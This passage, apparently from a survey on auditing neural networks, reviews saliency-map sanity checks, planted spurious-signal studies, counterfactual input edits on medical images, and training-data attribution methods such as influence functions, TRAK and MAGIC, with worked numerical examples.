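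*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions that depend on a group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which makes sense for something like a tag, where no single pixel means much.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit on feature rankings. If a tag and a certain scanner always appear together in the training data, one network may learn to rely on the tag while an equally accurate one relies on the scanner's contrast. No full ranking of the features can then be faithful to each network and also be the same for both. This isn't a problem for an auditor who examines one released network, because only that network's ranking matters. But a ranking for this year's version may be wrong for next year's, even if the two are equally accurate.

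### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a cruder problem. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output end, until nothing it had learned remained. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

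The heatmaps from the gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network like the gradient but discards negative values on the way, did not change. Its picture of a small bird looked much the same whether the weights were trained or random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the scores were shown. The pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but when the map showed only the size of the scores, the outline of the bird remained visible through several more stages of randomization.

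A second check used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and integrated gradients maps still showed its shape. An analyst could easily have taken either map for a sensible explanation.

This is partly because integrated gradients multiplies the summed slopes by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single layer of small image filters, where the slope at a pixel depends only on which units are active in its immediate neighbourhood. Evenly coloured areas all have the same pattern of active units and edges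 have different ones, so the map shows outlines. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird will find an outline of the bird convincing.

Researchers still use the check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, ran it on the heatmaps of a new image network and found that they changed considerably when the weights were random. Passing the check shows only that a heatmap depends on the network. An auditor who reads the heatmap may still draw the wrong conclusion.

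### Planted faults that the researchers know about

A stricter test is to build a fault into a network and see whether the heatmap shows it. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) did this for faults in the training data, the weights and the input.

For the data fault, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network also sorted backgrounds without any animal correctly 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Of 15 methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.08. Against a more lenient ideal, which allowed for the way each method highlights a bare background, all 15 scored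 at least 0.78. So the heatmaps did show that the network was using the background, at least to researchers who had planted the fault themselves.

The results for the other faults were worse:

- **Wrong labels.** They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For a given image, the heatmap from a network trained on the wrong label closely resembled the one from a network trained on the right label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.
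- **Reset weights.** Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again gave nearly the same maps after the upper layers had lost their training.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient's heatmaps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing (0.70), although the two networks' rankings of the pixels had practically no correlation (0.001).

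They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the network's predicted breed and a heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The testers rejected the networks with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Few gave the heatmap as their reason.

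The background fault was a better test of the heatmaps, and most testers did notice that the highlighted area was not what they expected. With the gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty network and 4 for a sound one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. But opinions varied widely, and some testers still recommended the faulty network.

### Planted faults that nobody has mentioned

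Real auditors do not know in advance that the bamboo is the problem. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation with hand X-rays sorted by the patient's stage of growth, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted three signals: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. In training, each signal appeared only on images of one class. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared on every hand X-ray from before puberty.

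They first confirmed by experiment that the network relied on the signal. They took images that had no signal and that the network did not assign to the class in question, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to that class:

spurious score = P(answer is the class after adding the signal | answer was another class before)

They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for all the signals. The cause was therefore established before anyone looked at a heatmap. What remained was to see whether the heatmaps would have led an auditor to it, and they measured this in three ways:

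- **Known signal.** How closely does the faulty network's heatmap for a tagged film match an ideal map that marks only the tag? A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** For films without a tag, how similar are the heatmaps from the faulty and the normal network? A high value is bad, because the auditor would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm.** For tagged films, how closely does the normal network's heatmap match the tag-only map? A high value is bad, because the auditor would blame a tag that the network ignores.

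These are the average similarities for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

An auditor needs the heatmap to differ between a network that uses the tag and one that ignores it. The scores in the "known signal" column are encouraging, but they differ from those in the "false alarm" column by only 0.09 to 0.21. On the dog photographs, the gaps almost vanished, and the normal network's gradient heatmap was even closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the faulty network's was (0.71). One possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which some heatmaps pick out whatever the network has learned.

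The "unknown signal" column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal a signal the auditor doesn't know about. But by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks. However, two normal networks from separate training runs might differ just as much, and an auditor seldom has a normal version of the faulty network to compare it with.

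The heatmaps were unreliable for the background blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur even when supplied. When they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, however. The researchers also tested influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on an answer. These also required the auditor to start from an image containing the signal.

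The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told some of them that the network might rely on spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for use. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Faulty network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Faulty network, informed |
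|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty network. Among participants who were not warned, those who saw an explanation were somewhat more doubtful about it than those who saw none, with a median rating of 3 (neutral) instead of 4. The effect is real, but a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a hospital from installing the system.

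### Signs that a program can read and people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that similarity scores like these are hard to interpret. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the "unknown signal" measure was 0.996, compared with 0.991 for heatmaps they had designed to be ideal, so a reader could not tell from the scores that the noise was useless.

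They proposed a different test. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a separate program, the detector, to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network. They then tested the detector on the remaining 60 networks. The detector's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

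With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on the first set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the second. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with lists of influential training examples, and 57% to 74% with a method based on concepts. The detector often worked even on images from an unrelated class with no planted signal. On the second set of shapes, it was still at least 98% accurate with heatmaps of these images, although a person could see nothing wrong in the heatmaps.

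So heatmaps can contain information about a fault that nobody has pointed out. This is consistent with the user studies, because the information was in a form that people could not read. Unlike an auditor, the detector had learned from 140 networks with known labels, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal that it later had to detect. The signal was "unknown" only in that nobody had described it to the detector. A developer with a list of likely faults could perhaps build a detector for each, though this would take considerable resources. The experiment does not show that such a detector would detect a kind of fault it had not been trained on, and even a correct alarm would not identify the signal.

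### How practitioners use explanations

People did better when they had more than heatmaps. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each to examine a network that classifies ten bird species. The researchers had planted several faults by choosing which photographs to train it on. For instance, every Gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and every pine grosbeak was a red male, so the network failed on the yellow females.

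The practitioners could look at SmoothGrad heatmaps next to the photographs and read lists of features in words. To make these lists, paid workers had described the highlighted regions of many heatmaps, and a program had identified which descriptions went with which predictions. The tool also included a table of the network's errors, a search function and notes on how experts recognise each species.

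Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. On average they found 3.5 faults along with a suitable repair, and the best found seven. Some spotted problems just by reading the word lists, since "cactus" and "water" are odd reasons for naming a bird. The lists named the unknown signal, which a heatmap of a single photograph does not do.

However, the study is limited as evidence for explanations. It had no comparison group working without them, so we can't tell how much they contributed. The researchers also discussed four specific failures with each practitioner after letting them explore. The plotted results leave out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two faults, which the paper attributes to their different idea of how to debug a model.

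Some people formed a theory from very few heatmaps and never checked it. One decided that the network had a general bias towards colour, found photographs of several species that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for anything more specific. Others assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted on a correct answer must be a good reason for it. Most started from the network's visible errors and seldom thought to look for correct answers with bad reasons unless the researchers prompted them.

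Faults of that kind are also easy to miss because few inputs may reveal them. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that user studies often show people only inputs that contain the fault. They trained a language network to judge whether film reviews were positive, after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie". On test reviews with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Some heatmaps of these reviews made the fault easy to see, because "movie" stood out as a reason for a positive verdict. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so an auditor who picked reviews at random would have to look at about 90 heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one review with it. Finding the group of inputs on which the network does badly would shorten the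 search considerably.

These user studies date from 2022 or earlier and mostly concern image classifiers, so people with newer tools might do better. But inferring a cause from a highlighted feature is still a weak point in recent work.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a content moderation classifier to detect toxic comments and used SHAP and integrated gradients to study its mistakes. Out of 4,000 test comments, it wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones and missed 120 toxic ones. SHAP tended to give high scores to a few striking words, such as insults or political terms, while integrated gradients spread the scores over more of the comment. Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier flags harmless comments because it relies too heavily on single trigger words.

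That may well be right, but the two methods explained the same classifier differently, and Dhara and Sheth had not planted a fault that could show which explanation was more accurate. A simple check would be to replace the suspected word with a neutral one, leave the rest of the comment unchanged and run the classifier again. They report no such test, so the role of the trigger words is unconfirmed.

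## How can a suspected cause be tested by changing the input?

In a simple paired test, the auditor copies inputs on which the model fails, changes only the suspected feature in each copy, and counts how many outputs change. For example, the auditor can replace a suspected trigger word and run the classifier again. The suspicion can come from a heatmap, a slice with a high error rate or a guess. If the model's outputs vary randomly, the auditor can use the same random seed for both versions.

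### A masked tag and its control

Suppose a network labels 40 healthy patients' X-rays as pneumonia, and heatmaps highlight the hospital tag on all 40. An auditor covers the tag on each X-ray with a patch and runs the network again. Ten of the answers change to "healthy".

It would be a mistake to blame the tag for all ten. Some of the 40 were probably close calls, in which the network gave pneumonia a probability just above 0.5, and almost any disturbance could tip those the other way. To estimate how many, the auditor goes back to the original X-rays and covers an equally large patch of background elsewhere. This corrects six errors. The effect of the tag itself is the difference:

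10/40 − 6/40 = 25% − 15% = 10 percentage points

That is about four of the 40 errors. Anyone who went by the heatmaps alone would have overstated the tag's role tenfold.

Even the difference of four X-rays could be due to chance. The only evidence of a difference between the patches comes from X-rays that one patch corrected and the other did not. The evidence for the tag is strongest if the ten X-rays that the tag patch corrected include all six that the control corrected. Four X-rays were then corrected only by the tag patch, and none only by the control. If the tag had no special effect, a split of four to none in its favour would still happen one time in 16. If the two patches had only three corrections in common, the split would be seven to three, and a split at least that favourable to the tag would happen by chance 17% of the time. The auditor needs more X-rays, and preferably many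 control patches on each.

The auditor should also cover the tag on X-rays the network got right. On some of them, the tag may be outweighing another spurious signal that points to the wrong answer. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that removing a simplified linear model's reliance on one spurious signal can turn right answers into wrong ones for this reason.

Counting changed answers can also miss a real influence. For example, a network might add up evidence and diagnose pneumonia if the total is above zero. On one healthy patient's X-ray, the lungs contribute −2, the tag +3 and a chest drain +3, so the total is +4. Removing either the tag or the drain leaves +1, which is still pneumonia. The diagnosis changes only when both are removed and the total falls to −2. But each single edit lowers the score by 3, so an auditor who records scores as well as answers will notice both influences.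 In Alavi's linear model, ranking edits by how much they change the score finds the spurious signals in order of strength, whereas a search that stops when no single edit changes an answer can stop too early. The same thing happened with deep networks that Alavi trained to tell cats from dogs.

### Ways of making the change

Covering part of an image takes little compute, and the result is easy to inspect. But the patch adds edges and may hide something else that matters. It can also stand out more than what it covers, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi's grey square did.

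For tables of facts, such as loan applications, an auditor can compute the smallest change that would alter the decision. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, call an input on the boundary between two answers a flip point. If z₁(x) is the model's score for "yes" and the scores for "yes" and "no" add up to 1, the nearest flip point to an input x is the x̂ that solves

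minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = 1/2

The auditor tests a suspected feature by changing only that feature. If the model refuses at age 40 and accepts at 60, a program tries 50, then 45 or 55, and keeps halving the gap until it finds the age at which the decision changes.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrate this with a model that would refuse bail to an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. Having a job would not change the recommendation, but being 54 or having no prior arrests would. The smallest change that would alter it is being 45 with one prior arrest. Somebody has to decide how many years of age count as much as one arrest, and that decision affects which change is smallest. The changed input may also describe an unlikely person. For example, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn against raising an applicant's income while holding net worth fixed, since the two usually go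 together. With photographs, tiny changes spread over many pixels can flip the model's answer, so the nearest flip point may not correspond to any feature a person could name.

A simulator gives the auditor direct control over the scene. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes SEDE, a program for testing networks used in cars, including some that estimate the direction of a person's head or gaze. SEDE starts from groups of similar real images on which a network fails. It then uses the simulator to generate matching images, some on which the network fails and some on which it succeeds, and describes the failures as ranges of settings. The description might be "head turned more than 40 degrees, with light from the left". This is still only a pattern, but the auditor can now vary the light while keeping the head still.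 Some changes still have side effects, since turning a simulated head also moves its shadows. The auditor also can't vary anything the simulator's makers left out, and a result on simulated faces may not hold for real ones.

Generative models can edit real photographs on instruction, for example by removing a car or adding signs of a disease, but they often change other things too. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) gives examples in which an instruction to change the weather also changed the positions and colours of vehicles, and others in which it had no noticeable effect. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) warns that edits meant only for the face may alter a person's apparent age, expression or hair.

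Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured these side effects on chest X-rays by having the editor add increasing amounts of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A separate classifier scored each edited X-ray from 0 to 1 for effusion and for 14 other findings that should have stayed the same, such as fractures and support devices. The median drift in those other findings was 0.46. When Zhou constrained the editor to keep them unchanged, the drift fell to 0.20, and the editor still increased the effusion almost as steadily. Drift was larger for findings that tend to accompany effusion. The classifier may confuse such findings with effusion, so some of the drift could be classifier error. Still, an auditor who used the unconstrained editor to test a network's response to fluid might partly be measuring its response to other changes, such as an added support device.

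Automatic checks catch some bad edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that an edit should affect, then requires that enough pixels change inside it and few change outside. This would catch an edit that accidentally moved a car outside the region, but not one that accidentally aged a face inside it.

People can also inspect a sample of the edits and correct the measured rate for damaged ones. Suppose 28% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the model's answer, and inspectors find that 10% of the edits that passed had damaged the evidence for the right diagnosis. If none of the damaged edits changed an answer, the rate among the sound ones is 0.28/0.90, or 31%. If all of them did, it is (0.28 − 0.10)/0.90, or 20%, so the true rate lies between 20% and 31%. Alavi uses the higher figure, with an allowance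 for sampling error, as an upper limit on how often a model could fail on such edits.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and investigated what they had learned. One of their datasets resembled those in the earlier work. Its 112,120 COVID-negative X-rays all came from one American hospital, and its 408 COVID-positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In the other dataset, both kinds of X-ray came from the Valencia region of Spain.

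With either training dataset, the networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources. Their AUC on the other dataset fell to 0.70 or 0.76, depending on which one they had trained on. Simpler networks did no better. Counting Spanish X-rays as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, which makes it less likely that the drop came from the two datasets defining the disease differently.

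Heatmaps often highlighted the letter that marks the left or right side of the body, which had a different style in each source. To test whether this marker affected the predictions, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also noticed that the shoulders tended to be higher in X-rays with COVID-19, so they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners and again compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches.

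They reported the network's output as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of COVID-19. The table converts these to probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | over 99.9% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | under 0.1% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
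| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved up | −11.24 → −4.77 | under 0.1% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

The control makes this strong evidence that the marker and the shoulders affect the score on these X-rays. However, with a cut-off of 50%, none of the three edits would have changed the diagnosis, although the second came very close. The experiment therefore does not show that a marker alone caused a misdiagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That estimate rests mainly on the drop in AUC between datasets, because edits to selected X-rays cannot measure a share of overall performance.

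Other shortcuts are harder to cover with a patch. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A network could use such a difference without relying on any particular part of the image.

### Skin lesions and generated images

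Skin colour and texture pose the same problem because they extend across a whole photograph. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were publicly available smartphone apps.

For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training rewarded realistic images that stayed close to the original. Two dermatologists then compared the versions and wrote down every difference they saw, without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. They did this for 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

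For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Other differences, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pinker background, had little medical justification. For one classifier, modelled on a competition winner, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the dermatoscope pairs.

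The classifier gives different answers for the two images in every pair, because the researchers discarded pairs where it did not. The images usually differ in several features, so a pair alone does not show which ones mattered. For example, the Scanoma app misclassified a benign lesion as melanoma, and the comparison pointed to both dark pigment and a lack of visible skin grooves. Either feature alone might have been enough to cause the error, or it might have taken both.

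DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore tested pinkness separately. They changed only the colours of 20,260 images, using a fixed formula, and ran the classifiers again. A classifier called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that colour balance affects the classifiers, and in practice a different camera or lamp could change the colour balance. The researchers could not edit most of the other features as cleanly. They also could not tell whether darker background skin in the "malignant" versions represented the patient's skin tone or poor lighting.

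### Edits that should change the answer

In these medical audits, the auditor looks for outputs that change even though the correct diagnosis stays the same. An auditor can also edit an input so that its correct answer changes, then check whether the system repeats its original answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images, each with an original and an edited version that changed the number of something familiar, such as an animal's legs. Qwen-3B, a small model that takes both images and text, counted correctly in 138 of the originals but in only 6 of the edited images. In 131 of the 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit.

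So in most cases, the number of legs in the picture did not determine the answer. The model may have recognised the animal and given the usual number. A differently worded question produced nearly the same result, with 120 repeated answers out of 132, so the phrasing is unlikely to have been the cause.

### Edited inputs may be unlike the training data

An edited input, such as an X-ray with a grey square on it or a face with slightly wrong skin, may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Its output may then change because the input is strange, not because the suspected feature is gone. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) reports this problem in a model that generates sound for silent video. Turning the video grey should not affect the sound, so a change would suggest that the model relies on colour. The researchers also added random noise to the pixels to see how the model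 reacts to unusual input in general. Further training made the model less sensitive to changes in colour, but they could not tell whether it had simply become less sensitive to unusual input of any kind.

Auditors usually address this by using a control edit that is unusual in the same way as the test edit. Alavi argues that if an auditor replaces a forest background with water, the control should replace it with another forest, because any large edit can change the score. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee took their swapped markers from real X-rays and compared them with random patches that were the same size and introduced similar edges. Fahmy's simulator had also supplied training images, so the networks had already been trained on similar pictures.

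No control matches an edit in every respect, but an auditor can gain confidence by editing the same feature in several ways, such as covering a hospital tag, filling its space with nearby texture, and replacing it with another hospital's tag. These edits have different side effects, so if all three change the output by more than their controls do, the tag is the most likely explanation.

### Features that nobody has suspected

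A paired test can confirm or rule out a feature as a cause only if someone thought to change that feature. The skin-lesion audit partly avoids this limit because its generative model produces changes that alter the classifier's output, and people name the differences afterwards. They can still miss differences that are too subtle to see or have no name.

Programs can also propose possible causes. One of Alavi's methods compares captions of images that are difficult for a model with captions of images it classifies confidently and correctly. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, and the program tests each one by editing images. The program picked the right edits when it could choose from a library of exact ones. When a generative model made the edits instead, the retrained models beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits, so the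 method depends on making the edits well in addition to identifying the right feature.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a feature a model may rely on, edits or generates images to test it, and writes down a conclusion. The agent then generates new images with and without the feature, and starts again if the model's scores do not differ as expected. The researchers tested it on 130 object detectors with planted causes, such as a bird detector that gave lower scores away from beaches. The agent's conclusions predicted the detectors' scores better after each round, and better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. It did less well when the planted cause ran against common associations, as with a glasses detector that gave higher scores when the wearer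 was young. This may be because the language model that proposes the features is biased toward those that seem plausible.

The agent also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The final check compares newly generated scenes, so the pedestrians on crosswalks may also have differed from the others in pose or distance. A better test would remove the crosswalk from each picture and leave the pedestrian unchanged.

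Li and colleagues also built ten detectors with two planted causes each. When a detector needed both features, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. An auditor who has confirmed one cause can reduce the risk of missing another by removing the first from all the test images and searching again.

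## Can an error be traced to particular training examples?

Painting out a hospital tag can show that a network relies on it, but not how training produced that reliance. To find that out, an auditor has to ask about the training data. The exact question is how the output would differ if the developers had left out certain examples and trained the network again:

effect of G = f(S) − f(S without G)

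Here S is the full training set, G is the group of examples in question, and f is the output of a network trained on the data in brackets. Suppose a network trained on S gives a healthy patient a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, and one trained without G gives 0.3. The effect of G is then 0.5.

Testing every film in a set of 20,000 this way would take 20,000 training runs, and testing every pair would take almost 200 million. Training data attribution is meant to estimate the effect without retraining each time.

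### The influence function

The best-known way to estimate the effect of leaving out a training example is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The method calculates what would change if the example counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to leaving it out.

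Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, θ̂ the weights at which it is lowest, and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on a single example z. The calculation uses two quantities:

- The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, one for each weight.
- The Hessian H is a table of the rates at which those slopes, for the average loss, change as each weight changes. It describes how sharply the loss curves around θ̂.

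At the lowest point, the slopes of the average loss are all zero. If z now counts for a little more, by an amount ε, the lowest point moves by some small step Δ. At the new lowest point, the slopes must again add up to zero. Moving by Δ changes the slopes of the average loss by about HΔ, and the extra weight on z adds ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂), so

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

In the average, each example counts for 1/n, so leaving z out means setting ε to −1/n. To get the effect on one test input, the last step multiplies Δ by the slopes of the loss on that input:

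change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Leaving out a training example z has a large effect on the test loss if z moved the weights in a direction that strongly affects that loss, and moving them back would raise the loss on the other examples only slightly.

### A model of three numbers

The mean of 1, 2 and 9 is 4. It is also the value of θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(z − θ)², so we can treat it as a model with one weight and three training examples. For the example 9, the gradient is θ − z = 4 − 9 = −5. The Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that dropping the 9 will change the mean by

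Δ ≈ (1/3) · (−5) = −1.67

and so move it from 4 to about 2.33. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change by a third, because it calculates the resistance from all three numbers, when only two remain after the 9 is removed. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/3 corrects for this and gives the exact change, −2.5.

With 20,000 numbers, the formula's estimate of the effect of dropping one would be off by only 0.005%. The formula would still be inaccurate for large groups. If a fifth of the numbers were dropped, it would underestimate the change in the mean by 20%.

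### From simple models to deep networks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small image network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86 across the 100 most influential training examples. However, they retrained this network from its existing weights instead of from scratch, which keeps the new network close to the old one and so favours an estimate based on small changes.

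Koh and Liang also traced a fault they had planted in a simple model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see in the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. But when they computed the influence of each of the roughly 20,000 training patients on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

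The formula's assumptions don't hold for deep networks. The loss has many local minima instead of a single lowest point, and training often stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian is also too large to compute. For the pneumonia network with 6,963,081 weights, it would have about 48 trillion entries, so programs use approximations such as EK-FAC. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that the effect of one example is also spread thinly over a huge number of weights, which makes it hard to separate from noise.

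### Scoring the estimates, and two better methods

A list of influential examples can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers need a way to measure its accuracy. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train a network on each of many random subsets of the training data and record its output for one test input. The attribution method then predicts each output by adding up its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one. In practice this takes 100 to 500 trained networks.

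An auditor with enough computing power could also find the influences by retraining the network many times and fitting the scores to the retrained networks' outputs. This approach, called datamodels, works well but can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

TRAK needs much less computation than datamodels and only a handful of trained networks. It treats the network as a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. An example's features are the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights, which TRAK compresses into a much shorter list by random projection. It then uses a standard formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression, with the same kind of correction as in the three-number example. In tests on image and language classifiers, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels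 while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors that each shortcut introduces. Replacing the network with a simpler model makes the estimates substantially wrong, but they still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the slopes too far can hide the influential examples altogether. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

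Networks trained on the same data differ because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Earlier methods estimate how a newly trained network would behave on average, but an auditor investigating a misdiagnosis usually wants to know about the network that made it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes all the random choices, so that the same data always produces the same network.

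MAGIC also avoids approximating the Hessian. It starts from the final output and works backwards through every step of training. At each step it calculates how the output would have changed if each example had counted for slightly more, then adds up the results. On an image classifier, with a random 1% of the training data left out, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a small language model, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The earlier methods were designed for a different task, predicting average behaviour, which may explain part of the gap.

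MAGIC's scores fall as more data is left out because, like the influence function, it extrapolates from small changes. The test also leaves out examples at random, whereas an auditor wants to remove the most influential ones, which may change the network far more. The calculation takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network, and it must be repeated for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to handle many outputs at once.

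MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not respond this way. One workaround is to begin the analysis after a few hundred steps of training, but this does not measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Grouping errors by their training examples

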